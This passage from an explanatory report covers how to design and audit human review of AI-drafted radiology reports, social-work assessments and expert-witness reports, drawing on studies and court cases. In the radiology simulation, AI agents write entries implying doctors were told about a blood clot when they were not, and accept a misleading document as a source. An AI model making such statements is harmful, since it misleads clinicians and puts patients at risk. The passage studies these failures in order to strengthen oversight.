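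The answer can also change within a single hospital. If drafting software starts to receive earlier X-rays and the patient's notes, a radiologist loses some of her advantage, and a comparison from the year before no longer shows whether it helps when she overturns a draft.

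## Designing the review step

Whoever sets up the drafting software decides whether a radiologist sees the draft or the image first, and what she must do before signing. A hospital can change these settings without hiring or retraining anyone.

### Reading the draft first or last

The simplest design shows the reviewer the draft and the source material together. This probably saves the most time, but she sees the software's answer before forming her own. Alternatively, she can examine the source material and record a short view, such as "lungs clear, unsure behind the left collarbone", before opening the draft. The note takes a few seconds for an X-ray and perhaps half an hour for a thick case file.

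*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing doctors an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. Seventy US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The software then set the doctor's and the AI's analyses side by side and commented on the differences. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources only, 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first.

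The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. They took about 10.5 minutes per case, compared with 11.5 for the others, or 12 once the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure.

The trial suggests that showing the draft at once helps doctors absorb good advice, but a different order may be better for catching a bad draft. The AI alone scored 87%, and nobody had planted errors in its answers, so a doctor who copied them would have done well.

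Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied bad advice more directly. They tested three designs that interrupt automatic acceptance, including one that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with simple explanations of the AI's answer. The participants were not professionals reviewing long reports, but this result is the more relevant one for a reviewer whose main job is to catch errors.

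If the reviewer gives her view first, the software must draft without access to it. In a sample of 58 cases from the Everett trial, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the same effect on 61 published cases with 21 configurations of eight models. Models given the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the right diagnosis were less likely to list it themselves, by 5.4 percentage points on average and almost 30 for GPT-4o. A radiologist who types a mistaken impression into the drafting software may therefore get her mistake back as apparent confirmation. To prevent this, the software can save its draft before it receives her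 note, and show her the draft only after she has saved the note.

### Highlighting parts of the draft

Drafting software can also highlight passages that seem to need attention. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, a pilot with 20 chest CT scans. Three readers, two of them still in training, started their reports from either a standard template for a normal scan or a simulated AI draft with every abnormal finding highlighted. The researchers planted one to three errors in half of the drafts.

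The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the drafts, though one reader's average time rose. Final reports had an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 with the template. With 59 reports, that difference could easily be chance. Four of the researchers work part-time for a company that makes radiology AI.

Because every draft had highlights, the pilot can't show whether they helped. This kind of highlighting also directs the reader away from omissions. The software highlighted whatever the draft called abnormal, whether or not it was right, so a false finding stood out in colour. But if the draft missed a nodule, the relevant line still read "no mass" in plain text, like every other normal line.

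Marking uncertain passages instead seems more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial with traffic-light ratings described earlier, scores were better with the marks. But a model can be confident and wrong, and a reviewer who sees a green mark may look less carefully than she would have with no marks.

Giving reviewers an AI-written explanation can make them worse at spotting errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Some had only the document, some also had passages that a search program had picked out, and some had an explanation from a language model. Both aids made people faster, but those with the explanation relied more on the answers and were worse at spotting wrong ones. The original passage is therefore safer to put beside a draft than more generated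 text.

### Questions before approval

Software can block a sign-off until the reviewer has answered a question or given a reason. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a term that also covers making her decide before she sees the AI's draft. It adds a minute or two per report and causes some irritation. A box that says "I have checked this draft" is useless because she can tick it without reading anything.

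The wording of the question matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before accepting the draft, one group had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third had to do both.

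The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions worked no better and may have worked worse. But participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so a hospital that chose its questions by staff preference might well pick the less effective one.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three forcing designs reduced the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found that forcing was less helpful for these people than for those who do enjoy it. The reviewers most likely to skim may therefore benefit least.

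### A second human reader

In routine breast screening, two radiologists typically read each mammogram independently, and the programme has a procedure for settling disagreements. This roughly doubles the reading time, but the second radiologist can find what the first overlooked.

The benefit depends on what the second reader sees. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw the first reader's marks by design, and the first reader was sometimes an AI. Second readers could confirm or dismiss those marks and add their own. As described earlier, they dismissed only about a fifth of the AI's false alarms on benign masses. A senior surveyor who checks a colleague's signed report is in much the same position as the colleague was with the AI draft.

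Arbitration can correct an AI's error only if the human readers don't make it too, as *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes. If the first radiologist signs a draft that misses a nodule and the second agrees, there is no disagreement to arbitrate. The second reader should therefore start from the source material and record a view before opening the report.

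### Closer review where errors do more harm

Few organisations have the resources for two full readings of every report, so they have to decide which ones get more attention. Lijo's model of checking time gives a rough idea of how much more. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, and a missed error becomes ten times as harmful, the best checking time rises by 5 × ln 10, or about 11.5 minutes. A report that could lead to a parent losing custody deserves a much longer check than a routine update, though not one ten times as long.

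Software can sort cases before a professional reviews them. The AI system in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* tagged some mammograms as normal and offered radiologists a list of only those, so they could read them quickly one after another. Some radiologists read all the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because that made it easier to discuss them with colleagues.

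Sorting like this saves time, but any cancer the AI missed is in the "normal" list, where radiologists read fastest. It is safer to sort by things the software did not decide, such as what the report will be used for and how serious its recommendation is. The organisation can also send a random share of routine reports for full review.

### What AI checkers catch and miss

A second AI system can also check the draft before or alongside the human. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak ran them between March and June 2026, so current models may do better.

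The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration (a public plan filed before a study begins). A careful human reviewer would probably have asked about unreported measures.

The checks were cheap, at about 30 cents per paper for GPT-5.5 and about $50 for one of the commercial tools. Reading the results would be the greater burden. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors, and the eleven systems and settings in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms, so the 93 does not show how useful the pooled output would be to a reviewer with an hour to spare.

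Telling a checker to be careful helps only a little. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an instruction to verify raised two older models' error detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%.

Fox and colleagues built pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single error, and asked AI judges to compare each note with the transcript of the consultation. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement. When the error was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

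They then tried five kinds of remedy:

- telling the judge to look for missing information as well as unsupported statements
- asking for a score instead of a yes or no
- asking eight times and combining the answers
- rewording the instructions by hand
- letting software rewrite the instructions automatically

Some of these made the judges flag more notes, but mostly because they flagged complete notes as well as those with omissions. One judge that gave yes-or-no answers flagged 42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of those without. Among the designs that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively.

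Splitting the task into separate steps worked better. A model first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, which gave it something definite to look for, and then checked whether the note contained each one. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and only 2.7% of the complete ones. When a single long instruction told the model to follow the same procedure, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones.

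Even the better method missed almost two-thirds of the notes with omissions. The rates also depend on the model. Fox and colleagues ran the eight designs with the model's reasoning switched off, to match the usual cost limits. When they tried a model from another family, which always reasons before answering, one of the simple designs flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and under 4% of complete ones.

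### Fixed rules and AI checkers in radiology

A rule-based program can catch some errors without a language model, such as by confirming that a cited report exists, belongs to the right patient and is the latest version. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared such rules with an AI checker in a simulation. Six AI agents wrote summaries for invented radiology patients, including notes on who had been told about a finding. An agent had to revise any entry that a safeguard blocked.

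| Safeguard | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, fixed rules and an AI checker | 13.2% |

The reduction from the rules alone could be chance, but the two layers together removed about a third of the serious errors. In one run, an agent was summarising a scan that showed a blood clot in the lung. Nobody had yet told the treating doctors about the clot. The agent included a finding from another examination and stated that somebody had passed that finding on, which could have suggested that the doctors knew about the scan. A rule blocked the entry because the report it cited belonged to the other examination.

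With both layers, 404 of the 595 blocks were false alarms that stopped a correct entry. The agents could try again, but a radiologist who faced about two false alarms for every real one might soon start dismissing them all.

Some records contained a plausible but misleading document, such as an outside letter naming the wrong side of the body. The agents opened this document in 83% of those runs, equally often whether or not they made a serious error. More than half of the wrong statements cited it as their source, so the agents had evidently read it and accepted it. A larger model, used to check the work of two of the agents, did no better, perhaps because the same document also seemed to support the wrong statement.

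### When the checker shares the drafter's blind spots

A checker's overall accuracy says little about how well it will catch a particular drafting model's errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false statement:

share accepted by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

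Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. For example, of 1,000 false statements that a draft might make, the drafting model would accept 100 and the checker 50, so the checker catches 95% of false statements in general.

| Correlation between the errors | False statements both accept | Share of the drafter's 100 errors that the checker catches |
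|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 95% |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 75% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 50% |

The checker is equally accurate in all three rows. But with a correlation of 0.3, it misses five times as many of the drafter's errors as it would if its own errors were independent of the drafter's.

Correlations of about this size are realistic. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the written answers of 15 open-weight models. In readings they took of the models' internal activity, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and that share rose slightly when they took the readings another way. Each model's accuracy also mattered, and it varied a great deal.

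Using a better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make errors that are more alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

Other results are more encouraging about mixing models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models review 30 texts and programs with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that had written the texts and programs plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

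The planted errors in Song's and Litvak's tests also differ from the mistakes a drafting model makes unprompted. A checker similar to the drafting model is more likely to accept those mistakes than planted ones, so these tests may make AI checkers look more useful than they are. A hospital choosing a checker should test it on real errors from its own drafting software.

A check is least likely to repeat the drafter's errors when it uses a different method or different information, such as what a social worker saw on a home visit.

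### A review design for a parenting assessment

The social worker from earlier sections needed ten hours to write an assessment by hand and six to fully check a linked AI draft. Both the social worker and these times are invented. The design below adds some of the safeguards described in this section, and the drafting software receives the whole file.

| Step | Failure it guards against | Minutes |
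|---|---|---|
| 1. She reads the file and saves half a page with her provisional view and the facts that matter most | Anchoring on the draft, and omissions | 270 |
| 2. The software drafts without seeing her half page | An AI draft that repeats her mistakes | 0 |
| 3. Fixed rules check names, dates and quotations, and whether each cited document concerns the right child | Mixed-up siblings and invented quotations | 0 |
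| 4. Another model lists the facts in the file without seeing the draft, then shows her which ones the draft lacks | Omissions she has overlooked as well | 20 |
| 5. She reads the draft, follows the link from every statement and corrects the errors | False or unsupported statements | 120 |
| 6. She writes down the strongest evidence in the parent's favour and where the assessment deals with it | A one-sided conclusion | 15 |
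| 7. If the assessment recommends removing the child, a second social worker reads the key documents and records a view before opening it | Errors that she and the software share | 60 |

The total is just over eight hours, or seven if the case doesn't need a second social worker. The council still saves two or three hours, compared with four without the extra steps.

Suppose the draft again states that the mother missed three contact sessions, and the log linked in step 5 seems to confirm it. The social worker has a better chance of finding the health visitor's note about the closed centre in step 1, when she reads the file without the draft's version in mind. If she overlooks the note, the model may list it in step 4 as missing from the draft, and the question in step 6 gives her a reason to look for an explanation that favours the mother.

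If the note never reached the file, she would not find it through any of these steps. She would have to ask the mother why the sessions did not happen.

Nobody has tested this combination, and the Ghosh experiment suggests that extra prompts don't always add protection. If the council can't spare eight hours, it should drop the AI's list of missing facts rather than the social worker's half page. The best comparable method caught little more than a third of the clinical notes that had omissions, and the half page is the only record of what she thought before she saw the draft.

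## How courts test an expert's sign-off

A social worker who saves half a page of provisional views before opening an AI draft can show later that she had a view of her own, and in a court case she may well be asked to. The other side reads her report before the hearing, has a lawyer look for its faults, and can question her under oath. This scrutiny has exposed several careless sign-offs since 2024, mostly because the expert left traces of the AI in the report or in her files.

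### The duty to the court and the statement of truth

Rule 35.3 of the Civil Procedure Rules requires an expert in an English civil case to help the court on matters within her expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay her. A surveyor hired by a homeowner to explain a cracked wall must therefore tell the court if she thinks the homeowner caused the crack.

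Her report ends with a statement of truth, in which she confirms that she has made clear which facts are within her own knowledge, that those facts are true, and that her opinions are her "true and complete professional opinions". She also acknowledges that anyone who makes a false statement without honestly believing it may face proceedings for contempt of court.

This wording doesn't fit AI drafting well. A date that software copied from a case file is not within the expert's own knowledge, even if she has signed the sentence containing it. Contempt would also be hard to prove, because the threat is aimed at people who don't believe what they sign, and an expert who trusts the software may honestly believe every word of a draft she never checked. In practice, judges have given such evidence less weight or refused to admit it.

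In US federal courts, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure calls for a report "prepared and signed by the witness" that sets out each opinion and its basis. The committee that wrote the rule accepted in 1993 that lawyers may help with the drafting, so the expert need not have written every word herself. But under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the expert must also show that her opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who can't explain how the AI arrived at a figure in her report will struggle to meet that test.

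### Questions in cross-examination

Suppose the surveyor's AI draft attributes the cracked wall to clay soil that shrank in a dry summer. The barrister for the other side might ask why she ruled out a leaking drain, or what measurement would have changed her mind. She can answer from what she saw if she worked out the cause on site, but if she only adopted the draft, she may have nothing to add to it. The barrister can also ask which software she used, what she asked it to do, and how the first draft differed from the report she signed.

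However, cross-examination may take place a year after a surveyor signs her report. If she signed without checking, she has had time to study the report, revisit the house and prepare her answers. Good answers show that she understands the report now, but not necessarily that she reviewed it before signing. A careful surveyor may give worse answers because she has forgotten the details. Cross-examination is probably more useful as a threat, because an expert who expects an hour of hostile questions has a strong reason to check the draft before signing.

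Many experts are never questioned in court about their reports, because most civil claims settle and in smaller English claims the court normally relies on the written report alone. In *TUI v Griffiths*, a 2023 case about a holidaymaker's stomach illness, the UK Supreme Court held that a party who wants the judge to reject an expert's evidence must normally challenge it in cross-examination. A badly checked AI draft can therefore decide a case if the opponent can't afford to question the expert or sees no reason to.

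### Cornwall County Council v M

In September 2026, a family court in Truro heard Cornwall's applications for care orders for three children. The Transparency Project describes the judgment by Judge Flexman, who had found in April that the parents had subjected two of the children and an older sibling to extensive physical abuse. The mother had since returned to her country of origin. The father, who was likely to be deported, wanted relatives in that country to bring up the children.

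An independent social worker, acting as an expert witness, assessed the parents and the relatives. Such assessments cost money and delay the case, but courts usually give them considerably more weight than the views of the council's own social workers. She submitted five reports, including updates. The first did not mention AI. In the second, she answered questions about its use, saying that she had made only limited use of Microsoft Copilot and had not used it for the professional analysis. She also said that she had reviewed the reports, and she accepted full responsibility for their contents.

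Her later reports contained remarks Copilot had evidently generated about its own writing. One described the new version as about half the length, free of advocacy and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Another praised wording that "keeps the tone balanced and analytical" while highlighting what had changed since the earlier assessment.

Anyone who read those pages properly before signing would almost certainly have deleted the remarks. They were an accidental test of whether the pages had been read, and they were much easier to spot than a wrong date or a missing fact. A reader who overlooked them could easily have overlooked subtler mistakes too. But she gave her assurance in the second report and the remarks appeared in later ones, so the assurance may have been true at the time.

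The judge saw "no significant issue" with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or help with grammar and spelling. He considered help with language and presentation low-risk, and described Copilot as a closed, secure tool that carried no risk of publishing confidential material. But he did not accept that the expert had used it only for these tasks. According to So, the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of her report, and he could not give her evidence considerable weight.

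Presentation and substance are hard to separate, as the remark about length shows. Cutting an assessment in half makes it easier to read, but someone has to decide what to keep. If the cut removed a grandmother's reason for missing a meeting, the court would see only that she missed it. Transcription software can also change the substance if it fills a gap in the audio with words nobody said, a risk JUSTICE has warned about.

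The family courts' practice direction requires experts to account for any third party's involvement in their reports. The judge also explained that this could cover AI as well as humans, so an expert in an English family case may already have to disclose AI's part in her report.

Giving the evidence less weight makes sense when a judge can't tell which judgements are the expert's own. According to the law firm CMS, the judge in *Godwin v Godwin* was similarly cautious about witness statements that might not have been in the witnesses' own words. But giving evidence less weight also harms people who did nothing wrong. The father's relatives may have had no other independent assessment to rely on, and a new one would have meant more delay for the children.

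### The engineer who asked for "0% at fault"

The Watson Grinding plant in Houston exploded in January 2020, killing three people and damaging hundreds of homes. *Jury awarded $118 million in damages to 7 victims* (Jones, 2025) reports that investigators traced the blast to a loose hose leaking propylene. 3M had serviced the plant's gas detection equipment. According to *3M's Disputed Role In Factory Explosion Heard By Texas Jury* (Martínez, 2026), businesses hit by the explosion argued that this servicing had failed to ensure the alarms worked, while 3M blamed the plant's "culture of carelessness".

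3M hired an engineer to write an independent report for one of the lawsuits. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) describes how his use of ChatGPT came out. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. The engineer's deposition (pretrial questioning under oath) stopped for three hours while he and others gathered his 350 pages of ChatGPT logs.

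The logs show that the expert told ChatGPT to create "an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care, and to show that the company was 0% at fault. He also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. Koebler reports that the expert used ChatGPT to write significant portions of the report.

The plaintiffs reportedly went further and alleged that AI had written over 80% of the report. A figure like that depends on how AI's share is measured. If the engineer had pasted in ten pages of his own analysis and asked ChatGPT to tidy the prose, a comparison of the wording might attribute nearly all of it to AI, although the reasoning was his. AI could also write only 5% of a report and still supply its whole conclusion about who was to blame.

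The request for "0%" is more damaging than any percentage. ChatGPT was likely to write a persuasive defence of 3M whether or not the evidence supported one, so its draft was no check on his opinion, even if he had first reached that opinion from the evidence and then wanted help arguing it. The question about the pictures is harder to interpret. An engineer may reasonably want help identifying an unfamiliar part, though asking looks bad if the part is central to the case.

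The engineer's fee also doesn't show whether he compared ChatGPT's draft with the evidence. He charged $475 an hour and $90,000 in total for a 30-page report, which is about 190 hours, or more than six hours per page. He could have spent most of that time on real engineering and still not have checked the draft.

Jurors don't normally give reasons, so a verdict would show little about what they thought of the report. The logs are much more informative, but the plaintiffs got them only because a lawyer noticed the overlay and the conversations still existed. The expert in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon* had no complete log of her team's prompts to hand over.

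### Fake references and a figure that kept changing

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota's attorney general was defending a state law prohibiting deepfakes meant to influence elections. He relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft it. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock admitted the errors after the other side failed to find one of the articles.

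Hancock stood by his substantive claims, and Judge Laura Provinzino did not object to experts using AI for research. She still excluded his declaration, writing that his citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court", and refused to let the attorney general file a corrected version. Hancock may have been right about deepfakes, but he had signed under penalty of perjury without opening the sources he cited, and the judge could not easily tell what else he had left unchecked.

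Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, describe court responses ranging from a mild admonishment to complete exclusion of the report, which can end an intellectual property case. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal magistrate judge in California struck out only one paragraph of an expert's declaration. An expert's signature also covers whatever her lawyers add. In this case, the cited article was real, but the lawyers had used Claude to format the reference, and Claude got the title and authors wrong.

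A fake citation is one of the easiest errors for an opponent to find, since it takes only a search, whereas an omitted study is much harder to notice. The known cases therefore overrepresent errors that are easy to find, and an expert who checks only her references will probably avoid this kind of embarrassment.

Judges can also test the AI themselves. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 case about a family trust in New York, an expert had used Copilot to cross-check his damages calculation. He couldn't remember what he had asked it or explain which sources it relied on. The judge asked Copilot a similar question on three computers and got three answers, between about $948,000 and $951,000. The answers differed by only 0.3%, but the judge thought any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence. A spreadsheet would have given the same answer each time and shown the expert's working.

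A court in New York let an expert testify in a lawsuit over an axe whose head came loose, despite the defendant's argument that his use of ChatGPT made his evidence unreliable. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* reports that he had already completed his report, which recommended fixing the head to the handle with a pin, when he asked ChatGPT about the best way to attach a hammer head. Because he had written down his opinion first, nobody could say that he got it from ChatGPT. However, ChatGPT's agreement added little support for the design, since ChatGPT may simply repeat common advice.

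### Permission, declarations and guidance

Courts and professional bodies have begun to write rules for experts who use AI. The rules differ mainly in when an expert has to disclose that use and in how much detail.

| Source | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | A practice note in force since February 2025 | The court's permission before AI drafts any of the report, then details of how the expert used it |
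| Academy of Experts | Professional guidance from January 2026 | Care in proportion to the risk of each use |
| Civil Justice Council, England and Wales | A recommendation from October 2026 | A declaration if AI generated or influenced the report's substance |
| Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | A proposal, not in force | Proof of reliability for AI output offered without an expert |

New South Wales has the strictest rules. An expert who wants to use generative AI to draft any part of her report must first get the court's permission, and must explain which program she would use and why. If the court agrees, her report must identify the parts she prepared with AI, and an annex must record how she used it, including her prompts, unless the court orders otherwise. The practice note does not count tools that only correct spelling and grammar or transcribe speech as generative AI, so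 it makes roughly the same distinction as the judge in Truro.

If a party asks for permission in advance, opponents can object before anybody has paid for the report, and the expert knows from the start that she must keep her prompts. In Houston, the lawyers had to work out mid-deposition what had happened. But applications take time and money. If AI drafting becomes routine, judges may also start approving requests with little scrutiny, as some professionals do with drafts.

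The Academy of Experts' guidance leaves decisions about using AI to the expert. It lists possible uses and grades them by risk, beginning with self-education, such as asking AI to explain a technical concept. The guidance is not a court rule, but it can matter in court, and the judge in the Cornwall case discussed it at some length. It is difficult to apply because one use can turn into another. A surveyor who asks a chatbot how clay soil behaves is educating herself, but if she adopts its explanation as the cause of a crack, her opinion has come from the chatbot.

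England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, first consulted on AI use in February 2026. The Law Gazette reported then that experts might have to declare that they had not used AI to help generate their reports. The council's final report in October dropped that idea for experts. It lets them use AI, but recommends a specific declaration if AI has "generated or influenced the substantive content" of an expert's report, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

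Ordinary witnesses would face a stricter rule, having to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that the working group wanted their evidence to be in their own words. The difference is reasonable, because a witness describes what she saw, whereas an expert has always drawn on other people's research and tools. Lawyers would not generally have to declare AI use in their written arguments, since they are already professionally responsible for them.

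An expert's declaration would have to contain enough detail for the other side and the court to test her evidence. According to So, the judge Joanna Smith, who helped to lead the working group, said the declaration might describe the expert's method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose. It would name the tool only in exceptional cases. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) notes that the report also recommends adding good practice on AI to the 2014 guidance for instructing experts.

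None of this binds experts yet, because the committee that writes the civil procedure rules has to act first. But in November Smith urged experts to start disclosing AI use immediately, and warned that those who don't could face searching questions in cross-examination.

### Proposed Rule 707 and the expert's signature

The proposed US Rule 707 addresses a different problem, AI output that no expert presents. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* gives the example of a defendant in a fraud trial who wants to introduce an accounting report produced by AI. If a human accountant presented that analysis, the judge would test her methods under Rule 702. Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standards to the AI's output.

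As drafted, the rule would not apply to most of the reports discussed here, because an expert signs them and presents them in court. The judge would still have to assess the expert under Rule 702. But if the judge looked mainly at the expert's qualifications and general method, a party could get a weak AI analysis admitted by having a well-qualified expert sign it.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) records a dispute over limiting Rule 707 to evidence offered without an expert. The committee's reporter, the scholar who drafts its proposals, was concerned about a "confusing system" in which a judge would assess the machine under Rule 707 and then the expert under Rule 702. A witness replied that the committee should take the time to write standards specifically for machine opinions. Two assessments would be more work, but they would address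 different questions, because an expert may use a reliable model carelessly, or may be careful but have no means of detecting a model's errors.

The US Justice Department opposed the proposal, arguing that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. A revised draft was still pending when the law firm Proskauer described the debate in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had received more than 70 written comments by its meeting on 7 May 2026, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Its options included revising the draft, consulting again and studying the issue further. Even if the committee had approved the rule that day, it would normally have taken effect no earlier than December 2027, because it still had to go through the Supreme Court and Congress.

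### How much a declaration helps

A declaration of AI use lets the other side's barrister ask which paragraphs the software drafted, what material it had, and what the expert changed. Without one, she may not know to ask about AI, and she can't request prompts that she doesn't know exist. Some experts should also check more carefully, or keep better records, if they expect to be asked about this.

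The scope of "influenced" is unclear, though. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that the proposed safeguards could cover even routine preparation and research. The lawyers were discussing ordinary witnesses, but the test for experts uses the same word. A surveyor who reads an AI summary at the top of a web search might have to declare it.

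Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI influences 60 of every 100 expert reports, usually through a search or a reworded sentence, and drafts the opinion in only 10 of those. If all 60 experts make the same brief declaration, only one in six declared reports contains an AI-drafted opinion, and opponents will soon stop paying attention to the declarations. Readers can identify the AI-drafted opinions only if each declaration describes what the AI did.

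Experts also can't always tell whether AI influenced them, because they may not notice that a draft has anchored them. A surveyor who reads the draft's explanation before visiting the house could honestly declare that her opinion is entirely her own, and be wrong. But she does know, and can state, whether she inspected the wall before opening the draft, which documents she read in full, and whether she first wrote down her own view. Opponents can check some of those statements against dated notes and files.

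Courts also risk punishing honesty. If judges give less weight to every report that declares AI use, an expert who used AI carefully has a reason to keep quiet about it. A careless expert has even more reason, and she may avoid detection if she deletes the chatbot's remarks. Courts could reduce this problem by treating declared, well-documented use more favourably than use that emerges in cross-examination. Judges would then have to consider how the expert used the software, not just whether she used it.

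Even a detailed declaration is evidence from the person whose review is in doubt. A social worker can write that she compared every statement with the file, but neither the judge nor the parents saw her do it. They can check a few statements themselves and ask for her notes, but someone has to pay for that work. The plaintiffs' lawyers in Houston had a reason to read 350 pages of logs in a lawsuit worth $61 million, while a parent's lawyer in a care case may have only an afternoon to check a report.

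The social worker in Truro had in effect already made a declaration in the second of her five reports, where she described a limited use of Copilot and assured the court that she had reviewed the text. If the rules had required a new declaration with each later report, she would have had to confirm that she had also reviewed the pages containing Copilot's remarks, but she might have signed it without rereading them.

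## Auditing whether sign-offs are substantive

A hospital can learn much more than a court about how its radiologists review AI drafts. A court usually sees one report, long after the radiologist signed it, while the hospital has thousands. The hospital can also save each draft before anyone changes it, log what radiologists open, and test them with drafts it knows to be wrong.

### What the records can prove

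| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The draft and the signed version | Exactly what she changed | Whether she checked the parts she left alone |
| Time with the report open | That she had too little time to read it | Whether she spent a long time reading or answering email |
| Source documents opened | That she never opened the contact log on screen | Whether she read what she opened |
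| Reasons for changes | Whether a change relied on evidence | Why she accepted everything else |
| A view saved before she opened the draft | That she had an opinion of her own | Whether that opinion was sound |

These records are more useful for detecting a missing review than for confirming a good one. They also depend on the software keeping the draft, which some products don't do.

The digital rights group EFF (2025) examined Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports from body camera audio. Police reports aren't expert reports in the usual sense, but officers sign them and courts rely on them. EFF found that the AI's draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed a disclosure. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches"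 for its customers.

Some police departments could not tell which reports had started as AI drafts. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because its officers had to mention Draft One in their reports.

California now requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. According to FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, they must also keep a record of later changes. Utah requires a disclaimer and the author's certification that they reviewed the report, so an auditor there has only the author's word that the review took place.

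### Edits that change the meaning

A hospital that has both the AI draft and the clinician's final text can separate changes of substance from changes of style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used software to compare the two versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian health system. The software found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. The researchers grouped these into 713 edits and coded each by what it changed, allowing more than one category per edit.

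| What the edit touched | Share of the 713 edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Terminology, such as abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Language and style | 7.2% |

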